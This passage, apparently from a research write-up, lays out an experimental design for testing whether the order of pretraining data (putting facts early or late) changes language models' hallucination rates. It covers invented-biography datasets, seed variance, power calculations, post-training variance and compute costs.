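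Researchers should use I/N (wrong answers as a share of all questions) for H, and report correct answers and abstentions alongside it.

### Building the experiment

1. Write biographies of invented people and divide the people into three groups. "Moved" biographies change position between orders. "Fixed" biographies appear at the same training steps in every run. "Absent" people appear only in the test.
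2. Add ordinary text and pack everything into blocks. From here on, only the sequence of blocks changes.
3. Arrange the blocks in the four orders shown in the table.
4. For each seed, train one model per order from the same starting weights. Do this once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that decays to zero.
5. Test all the base models on the same questions.
6. Post-train every model on identical examples and test it again.
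7. Repeat the experiment with larger models.

| Order | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Everything mixed, with a new shuffle for each seed | The same mixture |
| Facts late | Ordinary text, easy to hard | Moved biographies |
| Facts early | Moved biographies | Ordinary text, easy to hard |
| Reversed | Moved biographies | Ordinary text, hard to easy |

The reversed order runs the facts-late order backwards, so the moved biographies come first, as they do in the facts-early order. Comparing these two orders shows whether reversing the ordinary text changes the hallucination rate.

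If the fluency-first hypothesis is right, a model should hallucinate less when facts come early. But it will probably remember the moved biographies better if they come last, which would work against that effect. The fixed and absent groups avoid this problem because the timing of their own biographies never changes.

Using invented people also lets researchers control how often a model sees each fact. Some biographies could appear once and others 10 or 100 times, with different wording each time, as long as the counts match across orders. The counts matter because facts that appear once help set the minimum error rate of a calibrated base model, as Kalai and colleagues proved. The test also needs facts that models only partly learn. If every model gets 99% of the answers right, or 1%, changing the order can make little measurable difference. For a similar reason, Part 4.1 of *Physics of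 Language Models* limits each invented biography to 100 exposures when comparing how much different model designs can store.

Experimenters have to pack documents into sequences before they set the order of those sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues note that their training software shuffles documents first and then packs them, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Elgaar and Amiri avoided this by fixing the blocks first, which makes their study the closest existing precedent for this design. But they used a single random shuffle as the baseline and repeated runs only at their two smallest model sizes.

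The experiment needs both learning-rate schedules because a decaying rate can weaken the influence of whatever data comes last. Earlier curriculum studies usually used only one schedule. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a fixed learning rate throughout.

#### Adding real facts

Biographies written from templates are much simpler than ordinary writing, so the experiment also needs a version with natural text. The Wikipedia collection that Gottesman and colleagues labelled is well suited to this because it links each mention of a person or place, including indirect mentions such as "the team", to the training step at which a model sees it. Each block of text comes from only one document, so researchers could move an article without moving part of another. Searching for names alone would be less reliable, with precision as low as 27% in their tests, compared with more than 97% for searches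 using the labels.

The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on this text could answer few of a broad set of questions, so most of those questions would be too hard to reveal much about the effect of order. Researchers would learn more from questions whose subject and answer appear together in the text a moderate number of times.

#### Checking that the order changed what the models learned first

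A model trained on biographies first may still learn grammar before facts, because biographies teach both. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models learned the general pattern of the answers before any individual's details. Researchers should therefore test saved checkpoints for both grammar and factual recall. If the facts-early models still become fluent long before they can recall a fact, the experiment has tested the order of the data but not the fluency-first hypothesis.

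### Decisions to make before training

Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the new order, so they should write down the following choices first.

Testing three orders against the random one, each at the usual 5% significance level, gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. It is better to choose one main comparison, such as facts early against facts late, and treat the rest as secondary.

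*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that harmless changes to a prompt, such as shuffling its examples or the answer options, can change which questions a model gets wrong, so every model should get the same prompts. For base models, these could include a few worked examples with "I don't know" among the answers, because a base model may otherwise never abstain. Software can grade most answers about invented people by matching them to the known facts, which avoids the errors of a judge model.

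A model's benchmark scores change from one checkpoint to the next, even late in a training run. *Signal and Noise* found that a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 percentage points over its final 30 checkpoints. Researchers should decide in advance how many final checkpoints to average, and count those checkpoints as one run.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied had sudden jumps in loss and poor final scores. Leaving such runs out could hide a real effect if one order makes failures more common, so the main analysis should include every completed run, and a second analysis should leave out the failures. Stopping bad runs early would save little computation, because the team could not reliably predict final scores until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

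### Why a run counts only once

Suppose a tester asks one model 4,326 questions, the number in SimpleQA, and it answers 40% of them wrongly. The standard error from having sampled those particular questions is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 4,326) ≈ 0.74 percentage points.

This figure describes how much the score would vary with another set of questions, but not how much it would vary if the researchers trained the model again. All 4,326 answers come from the same weights, so a bad training run can affect thousands of them. Asking ten times as many questions would cut the sampling error to 0.24 points but wouldn't reduce the variation between training runs.

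Comparing single runs can easily mislead. If the scores of models trained with the same ordering rule had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two such models would differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. A researcher who treated all the models' answers as independent would find any gap above 2.1 points statistically significant. About a third of comparisons would show a gap that large, even though both models were trained with the same rule.

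*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared fine-tuning recipes with one run each. Repeating a recipe with different seeds then produced variation roughly twice the error expected from a test of 1,000 questions.

*ReScraper* (2026) is a good example of using repeated training runs to compare datasets. It compares two sets of cleaned web text by training five 400-million-parameter models on each. The average scores on a general benchmark were 15.4% and 14.2%, with standard deviations of about 0.4 points. The worst model in the better group beat the best model in the other. The statistical test used one score per run, ten in total.

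### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the effect, δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each order needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs. If σ is 1.5 points and δ is 2 points, n is 8.8, or about nine runs. This formula assumes that the researchers already know σ. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need ten.

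The 1.5 is only an illustration, and some published figures are lower. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation in accuracy, averaged over saved checkpoints, was 0.45 points on TriviaQA and 0.60 on Natural Questions, both tests of factual recall. If a model never abstains, its error rate varies exactly as much as its accuracy.

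The table uses the more cautious calculation, with σ estimated from the data:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per order to detect 2 points | Runs per order to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 points (TriviaQA) | 3 | 5 |
| 0.60 points (Natural Questions) | 3 | 7 |
| 1.5 points (illustrative) | 10 | 37 |

It would be a mistake to plan for three runs on the strength of those lower figures. 

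Madaan and colleagues kept the data order the same in all ten runs, whereas this experiment would vary it. They also studied larger models than most researchers could afford to train repeatedly. *Physics of Language Models* reports that chance alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the most useful set of small models for this purpose, but they graph the spread of accuracy without listing a standard deviation for each test.

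Varying the data order as well as the starting weights may not add much variation between runs. In the 300-million-parameter models of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, only slightly higher than when either varied alone. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* suggests that order may matter slightly more than starting weights, at least for how different kinds of text contribute to training, but neither result concerns hallucination.

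The safest approach is to measure σ in a pilot with the actual test, but a very small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, and with ten runs, from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. This may explain some of the extreme figures in the literature. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations from three training seeds that range from 0.03 to 0.56 points, and the 0.03 is probably low by chance.

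Three runs per order are also too few for a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the results follow a particular distribution. The test counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be split equally between the two orders in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With five runs per order it is below 0.01, which makes five a sensible minimum. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) shows why several runs are needed. It tested whether training on artificial languages first made later training more efficient, with three runs of each set-up, and found wide differences between identical repeats.

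#### Using the same questions and starting weights

Testing every model on the same questions removes some of the noise, because a hard question is hard for all of them. The more the models agree, the more noise this removes. Van der Wal and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 between the final multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in seed. If models agreed equally well on which questions they got wrong, the sampling error of the difference between two models would be 0.74 points with shared questions and 1.05 with separate ones. The standard deviations in the table already reflect this reduction, because they come from models tested on the same questions.

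Researchers can also pair runs that start from the same weights and analyze the difference within each pair. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the gain from the special first stage varied by 0.2 points across seeds (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7), less than half as much as the ordinary models' scores. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports that pairing cut the standard deviation of perplexity by about 30%, which halves the number of runs needed.

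Pairing models with the same starting weights would probably help less here, because the two models in a pair can't share a data order. The loss figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* imply that starting weights alone account for only about a quarter of the variance. If so, pairing would reduce the number of runs needed by roughly a quarter.

### Testing again after post-training

Post-training adds its own variation. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation of TriviaQA accuracy across seeds was 0.1 points with one fine-tuning method and 1.6 points with another. With a method as variable as the second, an experiment that post-trains each base model only once could miss a difference between them.

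The solution is to post-train each base model several times and average the results. If σ_pre is the standard deviation between base models, σ_post is the standard deviation that post-training adds, and m is the number of post-training runs for each base model, the standard deviation of the averages is

√(σ_pre² + σ_post²/m).

With σ_pre at 0.6 points and σ_post at 1.6, the standard deviation of a base model's average score is 1.7 points with one post-training run and 1.0 with four. The number of base models needed to detect a 2-point effect falls from 13 to 6 per order. The extra runs are worthwhile because post-training usually takes much less compute than pretraining. The four versions of a base model still count as one run because they share the same pretraining.

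### How to read the results

Besides the ordinary test, the researchers should run the two checks for abstention, which are forcing the models to answer every question and comparing them at the same answer rate. These checks can distinguish between results that have the same I/N.

| Result of the new order | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More correct answers and fewer wrong ones, even when models must answer everything | The models retained more facts |
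| The same number correct when models must answer everything, but fewer wrong when they answer equally many questions | The models became better at recognising their own errors |
| Fewer wrong answers, but no difference when models answer equally many questions | The models only abstained more, which a confidence cut-off could also achieve |
| Fewer wrong answers about moved biographies only | The models remembered recent facts better |
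| Facts early and facts late both beat random | Grouping similar text helped, whichever part came first |
| An effect under one learning-rate schedule only | The effect depends on the size of the updates, so it isn't a general effect of order |
| An effect in base models that disappears after post-training | Order changed the base model, but users of that chatbot would not benefit |
| An effect in small models that disappears in larger ones | Order mattered only when the model had limited capacity or training |
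| No difference, with a narrow confidence interval | Any effect is too small to matter much |

The best evidence for the fluency-first hypothesis would be a lower hallucination rate when facts come early in training than when they come late, for fixed and absent people as well as moved ones. The difference would have to appear under both schedules and when the models give equal numbers of answers. The checkpoints would also have to show that the facts-early models learned facts sooner relative to grammar.

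A claim that order changes the rate under only one learning-rate schedule needs its own test. An effect may be significant with a constant learning rate and non-significant with a decaying one only by chance. The researchers should estimate the difference between the two effects directly, which takes about twice as many runs. With σ at 1.5 points, they would need about 19 runs for each combination of order and schedule to detect a 2-point difference between the effects.

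A result of "no difference" is informative only if the experiment is large enough. With ten runs per order and σ at 0.6 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero rules out a 2-point effect. With three runs per order and σ at 1.5 points, the interval extends 3.4 points either side, so an estimate of zero does not rule out a 2-point effect.

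### Cost and model size

Testing four orders under two schedules, with ten seeds for each combination, takes 80 pretraining runs at each model size. Elgaar and Amiri report about 530 GPU-hours (hours on one A100 chip) for a model with 70 million parameters and 2,730 for one with 410 million, each trained on 300 billion tokens. At those rates, 80 runs would take about 42,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 218,000 at the larger. Experiments on the invented biographies need far less training, so the full design is most practical for them.

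Researchers could then use larger models to test only the most important comparison. *Signal and Noise* trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, in 23,000 GPU-hours on newer H100 chips. A similar amount of compute would be enough for ten runs with the facts early and ten with the facts late, all under one schedule.

Another way to save money is to branch several runs from one partly trained model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three continuations of a 1.6-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint 90% of the way through training, each with different data. Ten such continuations would cost about as much as two full runs, including the shared training. The three continuations' average benchmark scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, partly because they shared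 the first 90% of training. Branching this late can therefore test the order of the last tenth of the data, preferably from several separately trained parents, but not whether facts should come early.

Small models can show that order has an effect and help explain it, but they are less reliable for predicting the effect's size, or even its direction, in a large model. *Signal and Noise* compared models trained on 25 different text collections. On TriviaQA, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would work better at 1 billion parameters in 68% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 85% when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting exact matches. Probability is therefore a useful second measure for small models, although it doesn't show how often they give false answers. Predictions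 about order could be less accurate, since two orders of the same text may differ less in their effects than two different collections do.

Running the experiment at three or more model sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow. Suppose the effect is 4 points at 70 million parameters, 2 at 410 million and 1 at 1 billion. Nobody could safely extend that trend to a model hundreds of times larger, whose training data would also be far larger and repeat many facts more often. A developer would still need to test the order at a larger scale before adopting it, but the small experiments would show which order to test and how many runs to do.
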